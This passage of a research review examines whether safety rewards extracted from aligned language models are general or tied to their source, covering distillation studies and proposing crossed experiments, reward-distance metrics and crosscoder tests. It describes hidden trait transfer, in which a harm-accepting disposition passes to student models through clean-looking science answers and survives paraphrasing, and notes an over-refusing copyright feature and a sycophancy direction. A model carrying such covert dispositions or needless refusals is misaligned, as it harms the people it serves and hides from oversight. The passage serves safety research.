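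But most of the effects across models are small, and at least four fifths of the Pythia students with different starting weights didn't beat every control. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In OLMo, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing pretraining text.

The two papers also measured different things:

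| | Hadley and Gultepe | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both chat models | Small Pythia and OLMo models without chat training |
| Source of the teacher's preference | System prompt or steering vector | Fine-tuning |
| Teacher and student | Always from the same model | From the same model or from different ones |
| What counts as transfer | More answers name the animal than before training | The animal's probability as the next word exceeds every control's |
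| Size of the effect | Up to almost 100% of answers in Llama | Median gain of 0.8 to 35.3 points |

The results are compatible, because a gain of 0.8 points in a word's probability might not show up in a count of answers. Large effects seem to depend heavily on a shared origin, at least in Pythia, but small ones can occur without it.

#### Traces that any reader could pick up

Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. This removed the original order and context, yet the new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so what carries the preference probably differs between models.

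Word frequencies are the worrying case for extracted rewards because a reward can learn that certain tokens are slightly more common in the source model's responses without sharing any weights with the source. The model that reads the responses only has to represent those tokens, as nearly any language model does.

Token probabilities can reveal a preference more directly. In another set of experiments, students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, in a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, much of what passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M was the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name. Almost nothing passed once Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison. An implicit reward would also pick up such a preference, because it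 uses the same probabilities.

### A disposition towards harm in science answers

A similar experiment passed on a tendency to accept harm, a more serious trait than a love of pandas. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it, using 22 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to accept a risk to people. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to a shared set of questions. The resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

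They trained students from other model families on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where an agent can often reach its goal only by putting someone at risk. The table gives the percentage of such cases in which each model avoided the harm. Divergence tokens are those where the two teachers would have continued differently. They made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold".

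| | Qwen3-32B teachers | Qwen2.5-7B students | Granite-4.1-8B students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9 | 31.0 | 28.1 |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| Gap | 31.4 | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Gap without divergence tokens | | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| Gap without as many random tokens | | 27.1 | 26.1 |

The students, which were IBM Granite models, differed almost as much as their Qwen3 teachers did. Granite and Qwen3 have no obvious common origin, so this is a much larger transfer between unrelated models than most of those in the number experiments. However, the transfer isn't reliable, since the Granite students barely differed when their teachers were versions of Mistral-Small.

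Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. They take this to mean that the effect doesn't extend evenly to all safety behaviour. But the two Qwen teachers hardly differed on these tests either (5.5% and 5.0% compliance on HarmBench), so there was little difference to pass on.

The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less likely to pursue their goals in scenarios where only property was at risk. Part of what the students learned may therefore have been a general tendency toward inaction.

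Paraphrasing the teachers' answers didn't remove the effect. Each of the three student models paraphrased the answers before any distillation, and a clear gap remained in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. This is a problem for anyone who tests an extracted reward by paraphrasing responses, because a subtle trace of the source may survive.

### Passing on safety deliberately

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately distilled safety from a teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B. Its developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles. Safety acquired this way tends to survive later fine-tuning better than safety added after pretraining, and the distillation was meant to pass on this robustness.

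Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Write T for the teacher's probability of a response and B for the student's before training. Ideal on-policy distillation is then equivalent to reinforcement learning with β at 1 and the reward

log(T/B),

and the reweighting formula gives T itself as the ideal student. Distillation therefore doesn't divide out the teacher's own base, as the log-ratio of an aligned model and its base does. It passes on everything that affects the teacher's answers to the prompts used. Shang and colleagues limited this by using prompts from the safety pretraining data and giving ordinary chat training 30% of the weight.

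The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests on four benchmarks, before and after the students were fine-tuned on school mathematics. All the models had conventional safety training.

| Student | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

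Distillation cut the rise in unsafe answers by 57% in SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's ordinary counterpart, by 46% in the smaller Llama model, and by 29% in the larger one, which did slightly worse with distillation on one benchmark. The teacher's own rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. So some robustness transferred to the unrelated Llama family, but less than to the related model. Shang and colleagues used only one teacher, and the Llama students were also larger and needed a method for matching different token lists, so the weaker transfer may not be due to their being from a different family.

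Two variants with SmolLM2 failed. When the student trained on text written by the teacher, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 15.5% after the mathematics training. When the teacher had only conventional safety training, they rose from 1.8% to 15.8%. All these students had looked about equally safe before the mathematics training, so a reward extracted from their responses at that point would probably not have reflected the difference.

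Shang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation greatly reduced the probability of harmful words where the base model would have written them. The successful students may have learned to recognise harm, or to avoid vocabulary that usually accompanies it. Distillation's advantage over conventional training disappeared when 20% or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful, although the teacher remained much safer.

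### What students keep from their own base

Students also keep some of their old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write out how safety policies apply to harmful requests and then answer them. They trained six chat models without reasoning training on this reasoning and the answers. Larger and safer teachers didn't always produce safer students. Many students that answered a harmful request unsafely on one attempt gave safe answers on most of eight attempts.

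Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before distillation. The student's activations at the last token tended to be closer to the original model's when it wrote an unsafe response than when it wrote a safe one. So from eight responses they chose the one whose activations were least similar to the original model's. Averaged over all 42 combinations of teacher and student, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. Their method also reduced scores on mathematics by 8% and general knowledge by 11%.

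They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model. The reweighting formula gives reason to expect this, because training makes unsafe responses rarer but leaves responses with equal rewards in the same proportions to one another. Two students of the same teacher could therefore fail in different ways if their base models differ. Similarly, the reward models of Christian and colleagues kept preferences from their base models.

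The evidence is only correlational, though. Refusals with explicit safety reasoning are unlike what the earlier model usually wrote, so choosing the least similar response may just select refusals. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to ordinary instruction-tuned models, it changed the success of attacks by less than 3% on every benchmark. This kind of base behaviour may therefore persist mainly in models with distilled reasoning.

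### How much a successful transfer proves

An extracted reward may work on a related model because the two models share an origin. In Pythia, a preference unrelated to the training data passed far more strongly between copies of one model than between models with different starting weights. The retraining tests by Beigi, Bou and their colleagues used only the original base model, where traces of the source model should transfer most strongly.

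Success on an unrelated model is stronger evidence that a reward is general, because quirks of the source model's weights are less likely to matter there. But a preference for one animal also passed between Pythia and OLMo, so transfer to an unrelated model doesn't show that the transferred trait is safety. Tang and Yen's student models may have learned a broader kind of caution.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a reward could fail on a second model either because it is specific to its source or because the second model is hard to change. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of Pythia pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly, and that swapping teacher and student can greatly change the size of the effect. This is one reason to test rewards from several source models on each of several receiving models.

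None of these studies fits a reward to the traces, so the claim that extracted rewards contain them is an inference. It seems reasonable for a network like Beigi and colleagues', which does better by using any difference between the two models. A refusal and a recipe for poison differ so plainly that a fitted reward would probably rely on that difference first. Traces would matter more when the responses are otherwise alike, as with two refusals of the same request, or the many pairs in Bou and colleagues' data that probably contained no toxic response.

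## Experiments that would tell the two apart

Published aligned models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why the rewards extracted from them differ. If a reward extracted from a Llama model differs from one extracted from a Gemma model, the cause could be the pretraining text, the safety data, the training method or the reader. A crossed design includes every combination of these factors, so researchers can compare rewards from setups that differ in only one of them.

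The design proposed here combines existing methods. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but apparently nobody has put them together to test an extracted safety reward.

### A crossed design

Researchers could start with base models from three families, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They would safety-train each base model separately on two data sets, each written and labelled by a different group of people, and do each training run twice with different random seeds. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 source models. They would then use the same three extraction methods on every source model and fit each method three times, giving 108 extracted rewards. All 108 would score the same test items, each a prompt with several responses.

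| What varies | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|
| Base family | Mistaking a preference from pretraining for a learned safety reward |
| Source model within a family | Mistaking one data set's standard of harm, or its stock phrases, for safety in general |
| Reader | Mistaking a distinction that the reader makes for one that the source learned |
| Test items | Mistaking a cue in the fitting data for harm |
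| Random seed | Mistaking chance for a difference between models |

The 12 safety trainings would use most of the compute, since fitting a linear score to frozen activations takes little. The researchers would have every base model and every β from training the sources themselves, so they could compute each log-ratio directly and check the fitted rewards against it.

The design is worth running twice. In the first run, all 12 sources learn from the same explicit reward model. The correct extracted rewards are then the same apart from a constant for each prompt, so any disagreement comes from imperfect training or extraction. In the second run, each source learns from a reward model built on its own base model with its own data. Any extra disagreement in this run estimates how much the rewards themselves differ.

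Evidence on the effect of the base family is mixed. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models keep different values after identical training. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often a model prefers one prefix to another when the response that follows is the same. Each base model had its own consistent pattern of preferences, but reward models trained on the same data ended up with similar patterns. Perhaps the training data affected preferences about prefixes much more than preferences about love and freedom; safety preferences could resemble either.

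### Controls

Some of the control sources should produce a safety reward and others should not. A source trained on a known reward shows whether the method can recover a reward, as in the tests by Joselowitz and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues, and Bou and colleagues. The known reward for one such source should also include a planted quirk, such as a bonus for refusals that end in a question. If the comparison between sources doesn't detect the quirk, its failure to find source-specific parts elsewhere is only weak evidence that there are none.

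Another control is to train the same base model for just as long on a harmless style preference, such as short sentences, and extract a reward from the result. That reward should not tend to score harmful answers lower. If it does, the method is probably picking up something that any fine-tuning changes.

The last control source is a base model with no safety training. Comparing this model with itself gives a log-ratio of zero for every response, so a network trained to tell apart two sets of its samples should do no better than chance. A method that relies on outside labels may still produce an accurate safety score, and this control would show how much of that accuracy comes from the labels and the reader.

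#### Readers and matched wording

A reader with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. Its activations still depend on which tokens the response contains. If a reward fitted to them ranks the test items nearly as well as the original, then word patterns are enough to explain the original's accuracy. If a reward fitted to a pretrained reader without safety training does as well as one fitted to an aligned reader, then the distinction between safe and unsafe responses was already available after pretraining.

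The test items should include pairs that are worded almost identically, with one harmful and the other safe. Wang and colleagues made such pairs of prompts by turning a request about a bomb into one about bread. Testing a safety reward requires pairs of responses to the same prompt, such as "keep the tablets out of the child's reach" and "keep the tablets within the child's reach". The researchers should also mismatch wording and harm by adding a standard apology to the start of a harmful answer and removing it from a safe one.

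Editing can leave traces that mark a text as edited. The altered prompt in Wang and colleagues' example, "How to make a bread", is slightly ungrammatical. If all the edited texts are harmless, a score can separate the two texts in each pair based on clumsy editing rather than harm. Half of the pairs should therefore start from a harmless text that an editor makes harmful.

#### Unseen cases and new seeds

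Each fit should leave out one kind of harm and one model family, which are then used only for testing. For example, a reward fitted on insults and violent crime could be tested on answers about fraud from a model family absent from the fitting data. Repeating this with a different kind of harm left out each time shows whether success depends on leaving out an easy one. Results should be reported separately for each kind of harm, because Puri and Prakash found that bad advice behaved partly separately from the harms in a standard benchmark.

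Training a reward several times on the same data with different random seeds shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several reward heads on the same data, using a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the heads still disagreed about the same pairs on a test that included safety. Rewards extracted from two different model families shouldn't count as different unless they disagree by more than the amount expected by chance.

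The stage of training that gets the new seed also matters. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agreed much less on new data when their pretraining seeds differed than when only their fine-tuning seeds did. Repeating only the safety training would therefore underestimate the role of chance. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model again, but some small models, such as Pythia, are available with several pretraining seeds.

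### What each view predicts

The third view, that behaviour can't single out one reward, makes weaker predictions than the other two. It mainly predicts that rewards which fit the data equally well will disagree about answers the source model rarely gives.

| Test | Mostly general | Mostly source-specific | Behaviour can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different base families | Rewards agree about as well as within a family | Rewards agree clearly less than within a family | They agree on common answers and scatter on rare ones |
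| Same base, separate safety data | High agreement | Agreement falls with the source's habits | As above |
| Same data, new seeds | High agreement | High agreement if pretraining weights stay the same | Disagreement on rare answers |
| Safety source against style source | Rewards unrelated | Rewards partly agree | No firm prediction |
| New reader | Little change | No firm prediction, since a reader can distort any reward | Rare answers change most |
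| Matched wording, opposite harm | The harmful answer scores lower | Scores depend on the source | Equally good fits disagree |
| Training an unrelated base | About as safe as with the true reward | Much less safe | Results vary among equally good fits |

A reward that depends on a surface cue common to all sources would do well in the first two rows and fail when the wording is matched. No single row is enough to show that a reward is general.

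### Measuring how far two rewards agree

Subtracting one reward's scores from another's is a poor way to measure how much they disagree. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart by this measure even though they rank everything identically. A reward whose scores are all tiny is also close to its own negative, which ranks everything in the opposite order.

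A better method is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, separately for each reward. This removes the prompt-only constant, which behaviour can't determine. Dividing each reward's scores by their standard deviation then removes the unknown scale, and the two sets of scores can be correlated.

An invented example shows how much the first step can matter:

| Prompt and response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 minus average | Reward 2 minus average |
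|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison: refusal | 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Poison: vague answer | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison: recipe | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Insult: refusal | 16 | 11 | 2 | −1 |
| Insult: mild insult | 14 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult: slur | 12 | 13 | −2 | 1 |

The raw scores have a correlation of 0.89 because both rewards give higher scores to every response under the insult prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average score, the correlation is −1, because Reward 1 scores refusals highest and Reward 2 scores the worst answers highest.

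#### EPIC and STARC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, gave this method a formal version called EPIC. It first replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where γ is the discount factor and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. This cancels any potential-based shaping. In a single exchange nothing follows the response, so γ can be zero, and only the subtraction of the prompt's average remains. EPIC then turns the correlation ρ into a distance,

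√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.90 becomes a distance of 0.22, and a correlation of 0.98 becomes 0.10.

The averages and the correlation depend on which responses are used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of realistic cases. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC's averaging step can evaluate a learned reward on cases unlike its training data, where the reward's scores are inaccurate. Random strings of tokens would therefore be a bad choice for language models. A fixed mixture of refusals, safe help and harmful answers, written by models outside the experiment, seems better.

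Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to K, which measures how many times more often a case comes up under the optimised models than in the comparison. If the comparison has 1,000 equally weighted responses to one prompt and the optimised model always gives the same one, K is at least 1,000. With γ at zero, a typical reward size of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 16 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,600, far more than any possible loss in this example. A small distance is still encouraging, but the theorem adds little for language models.

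STARC metrics follow the same three steps with stricter requirements. They also treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in how they spread the same expected reward over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that these metrics give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of loss. This doesn't contradict the proof by Gleave and colleagues, because they measured loss differently and considered only the best policy for each reward.

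For a single exchange, one of the STARC methods also reduces to subtracting the prompt's average reward, with each response weighted by how often a chosen model gives it. The choice between EPIC and STARC matters more when the model uses tools or holds long conversations.

### How many sources are enough

A correlation compares two rewards at a time. With a dozen sources, researchers can use generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the variation in scores among its causes. For an extracted reward, the relevant causes are the items, the sources and the noise in fitting.

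Suppose each source's reward scores the same items, after the removal of prompt averages and differences in scale. Differences between items that all sources agree on have a variance of 0.60. The item-by-source variance, which arises when a source scores particular items higher or lower than the other sources do, is 0.25. Noise adds 0.15 for each fit, or 0.05 when the researcher averages three fits. With one source, the share of the variance that comes from the items is

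0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67.

Averaging four sources divides the last two terms by four:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.0625 + 0.0125) = 0.60 / 0.675 = 0.89.

This share is the generalizability coefficient. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to decide whether an audit of brand recommendations needs more repeated queries or more models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes the coefficient as the share of the variance that a new sample of measuring instruments would reproduce. Here the sources correspond to the instruments.

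| Sources | Fits per source | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 |

Refitting the same source can't raise the coefficient above 0.71, because it doesn't reduce the item-by-source variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks graded by language models. If a judge favours particular systems, only adding judges, not items, reduces the resulting error. The paper also explains why three repeats are useful. With one fit per source, a researcher would see a combined variance of 0.40 and couldn't tell how much of it was noise.

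#### Four sources from one family

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent draws. Suppose that 0.15 of the item-by-source variance of 0.25 comes from the base family and 0.10 from the individual source. Averaging four sources from one family doesn't reduce the 0.15, because all four share the family's preferences, so the true coefficient is 0.60/0.7875 = 0.76. A researcher with only those four sources couldn't distinguish the family's contribution from agreement about the items, and would report a coefficient of 0.75/0.7875 = 0.95.

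The wording around the test items can cause a similar mistake. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested a probe with 36 wrappers (ways of presenting an item in a prompt), made by crossing two sets of six. The model the probe was supposed to measure accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the probe's reported number. Treating the 36 wrappers as unrelated gave a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, but the correct crossed analysis gave 0.257. A test of extracted rewards should therefore vary the wrappers too.

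#### How uncertain these estimates are

A dozen sources is still a small sample. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to the safety scores of five models under different benchmarks and scaffolds (the software and prompts around a model). Its coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, almost the whole possible range. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. That variation is another reason to keep kinds of harm separate, since a single average could hide the fact that a reward works for only some of them.

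An analysis can show a source effect even when the data contain none. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* deals with this by generating artificial data in which every instrument measures the same preferences, then running the usual analysis on them. Researchers could do the same with noisy copies of one extracted reward. A real difference between sources would have to produce more item-by-source variance than the copies do.

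#### A cue that every source shares

A high coefficient means that the sources agree, but they may be agreeing on something other than safety. Suppose all four sources learned from data in which safe answers open with an apology, and the apology accounts for 0.40 of the item variance of 0.60. The coefficient is still 0.89, because the formula uses only the total item variance. If the researcher then gives every response the same opening, the item variance falls to 0.20 and the coefficient to 0.20/0.275 = 0.73, assuming nothing else changes.

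Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by the distances between them, and expect larger groups to be more likely correct because several methods reached similar results. That is reasonable if the methods' errors are independent, but rewards extracted from models trained on the same public safety data probably share errors. The matched pairs are therefore necessary even if rewards from different source models agree closely.

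### Control tasks for the fitted score

A score can also do well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes assigning a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, then relabeling the data set to match, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

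For a safety reward, researchers could list the opening phrases in the responses and flip a coin for each phrase to decide whether it counts as safe. If the reward reaches 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity (the difference between the two) is only 5 points, and its success on the real labels could come from memorising phrases. An accuracy of 60% on the random labels would give a more reassuring selectivity of 30 points.

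The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test data. If each response were labelled independently at random, no score could beat 50% on new responses, and the control would be useless. On the fitting data, a linear score with 4,096 weights can usually fit 2,000 randomly labelled pairs perfectly.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes safety, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. A score that detects only apologies could be highly selective because it does well on the real labels and badly on a hundred randomly labelled phrases.

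As a second control, researchers could shuffle the safety labels among responses with the same opening phrase. Any advantage of the real labels over the shuffled ones must then come from something besides the opening. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for probes trained on states from different positions in a model's reasoning. Because the probes might have learned only the position, it shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

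*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that learning random labels depends only on the probe, since a rich representation may make those labels easy to extract. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe itself learned very little. This objection matters less for a safety reward, because a score that can learn arbitrary phrases may rely on them, whether that ability comes from the score or from the reader.

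### Crosscoders

Control tasks and distances treat an extracted reward as a whole. Crosscoders might make it possible to divide a reward into a part that two models share and a part that only one has. A crosscoder is a network trained on the activations of two models as they process the same text. It describes both sets of activations as sums of features taken from one dictionary:

h_A = (sum of f_j × a_j) + a constant + error,

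h_B = (sum of f_j × b_j) + a constant + error.

Feature j has the same strength f_j in both models but its own direction in each, a_j in model A and b_j in model B. Only a few features are active on any piece of text. If the length of b_j is nearly zero, the feature helps describe A but not B, and researchers call it exclusive to A.

Most studies have compared a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model from the start and makes the rest available to both. One feature exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals over copyright, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. A source-specific part of a safety reward might contain refusal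 behaviors like this one, which has no close counterpart in the other model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared features to translate a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Llama to Qwen. The direction had a similar effect in both models, which is some evidence that the shared features match.

#### Known artefacts

Crosscoders can label a feature as exclusive to one model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens, both caused by a common training penalty, called L1, on the lengths of the feature directions.

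In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, so the penalty pushes its direction in that model to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the first model and a combination of other features in the second.

Minder and colleagues detect these errors by taking a supposedly exclusive feature and calculating the amount of it that best helps reconstruct the other model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. Most of the exclusive features passed when they used a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalize length. The check compares directions in one coordinate system, so for unrelated models it would also need a map between their coordinate systems.

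Ordinary crosscoders also tend to favour shared features, because a feature that helps describe both models lowers the error for both. Reserving features for each model corrects this, but it usually produced more false positives in artificial data with known answers. The results also depended on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen in every run, but some narrower political features appeared in only some runs. They add that most features exclusive to one model don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

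Two models can represent the same concept even if only one of them has a particular feature for it. Llama may accurately represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that matches Qwen's.

### Removing the shared or the exclusive part

If the extracted reward is a linear score with weights w on model A's activations, the dictionary divides it up exactly:

w · h_A = shared part + exclusive part + w · error + a constant.

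Researchers would first train the crosscoder on the source model and an aligned model from another family, using text that includes plenty of safe and harmful answers. Each feature contributes f_j × (w · a_j) to its part of the score. Researchers could then set one part to zero at a time and measure how much worse the remaining score ranks responses from models not used in the fitting.

If the reward is mostly general, removing the exclusive part should lower accuracy on the unseen models only slightly, while removing the shared part should lower it a lot. If the reward is mostly source-specific, removing the exclusive part should greatly lower accuracy on the source's own responses and might even improve the ranking of other models' responses.

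The shared part will usually contain many more features, so removing it could do more damage just because of its size. A fair comparison would also remove random sets of shared features that contribute as much to the spread of the scores as the exclusive part does.

The error term, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, needs its own test. Minder and colleagues inserted parts of the chat model's activations into the base model's and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's. Over full responses, the error term contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. If most of an extracted reward's accuracy comes from the error term, then the division into shared and exclusive features is weak evidence about whether the reward is general or specific to that model.

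Researchers would also like to know which of the removed features concern safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for such features in explicit reward models built on small Llama models. They scored each feature by

(activity on preferred responses − activity on rejected responses) / (sum of the two + a constant),

and asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety. This left 32 safety features. When they reversed the labels of the training pairs that most strongly favoured these features, new reward models did much worse on safety but hardly changed on ordinary chat.

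The ratings may not separate safety from refusal, though, since Shi and colleagues give refusing harmful requests as an example of a safety feature. Labels can also be ambiguous. GPT-4o described their top feature as capturing harmful or discriminatory content, but its positive score of 0.59 means it was more active on the preferred responses, perhaps because refusals that name the harm activate it. In the removal test, researchers should therefore check selected features against the matched pairs instead of relying on their labels.

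A reward that still works after its exclusive part is removed isn't necessarily general, because two models can share an apology feature. A feature shared by Llama and Qwen may be absent from Gemma. Repeating the test with several partner models would show how often the same features count as shared.

### Retraining an unrelated base

The last test uses the extracted reward to train a base model from an unrelated family. It is the most expensive test and the closest to practical use. Bou and colleagues judged their retraining by whether the average reward rose as it did in a run with the true reward, whether the model stayed reasonably close to its starting point, and whether toxic output fell at a similar rate. The same three measures would work for the unrelated model.

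Gleave and colleagues explain why retraining alone can mislead. Poor results may come from the optimiser rather than the reward, and a bad reward can still produce good behaviour if it misranks only answers that the model never needs to choose between. For example, if the correct order is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B, a model that can always give A will behave perfectly. The test should therefore include prompts on which the safest answer is difficult for the model to produce.

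A mismatch between models can also make a good reward look bad. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that training results dropped significantly when the reward model and the model in training had different starting points, even for reward models with high benchmark scores. An extracted reward could fail on an unrelated base model for this reason alone. Researchers can check for this by training an explicit reward model directly on safety labels, using the same reader, and giving it the same task.

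Here is an invented set of results. The percentages are rates of harmful answers.

| Receiving model | Before | True reward | Extracted reward | Directly trained reward, same reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 40% | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Unrelated base | 40% | 12% | 26% | 24% |

The extracted reward achieves 27 of the true reward's 30 points (90%) on the original base, but 14 of 28 (50%) on the unrelated base. The directly trained reward drops nearly as much, from 93% to 57%, so most of the fall comes from using this reader with an unrelated model, and little of it from the source. Without that comparison, the extracted reward's drop would look like strong evidence that it is source-specific.

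The comparison also needs control models trained on the style reward or on a score from a random reader, because either kind of training may reduce harmful answers by making answers short or incoherent. Researchers should count refusals of harmless requests as well, since a reward for refusing everything would bring harmful answers close to zero on any base model.

The judge of the results should be independent of the reader. *Helping or Herding?* found that when a reward model picks the best of several responses, other reward models with the same pretraining overrate the choice. A judge built on the same base model as the reader could miss the same mistakes, so people, or a model with different pretraining, should grade at least a sample.

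Finally, experimenters should use each extracted reward to train several receiving models. If an extracted reward fails on every base model unrelated to its source, but the directly trained reward succeeds on them, the extracted reward is probably specific to its source. If even the true reward has little effect on a base model, that model can't help tell the extracted rewards apart.
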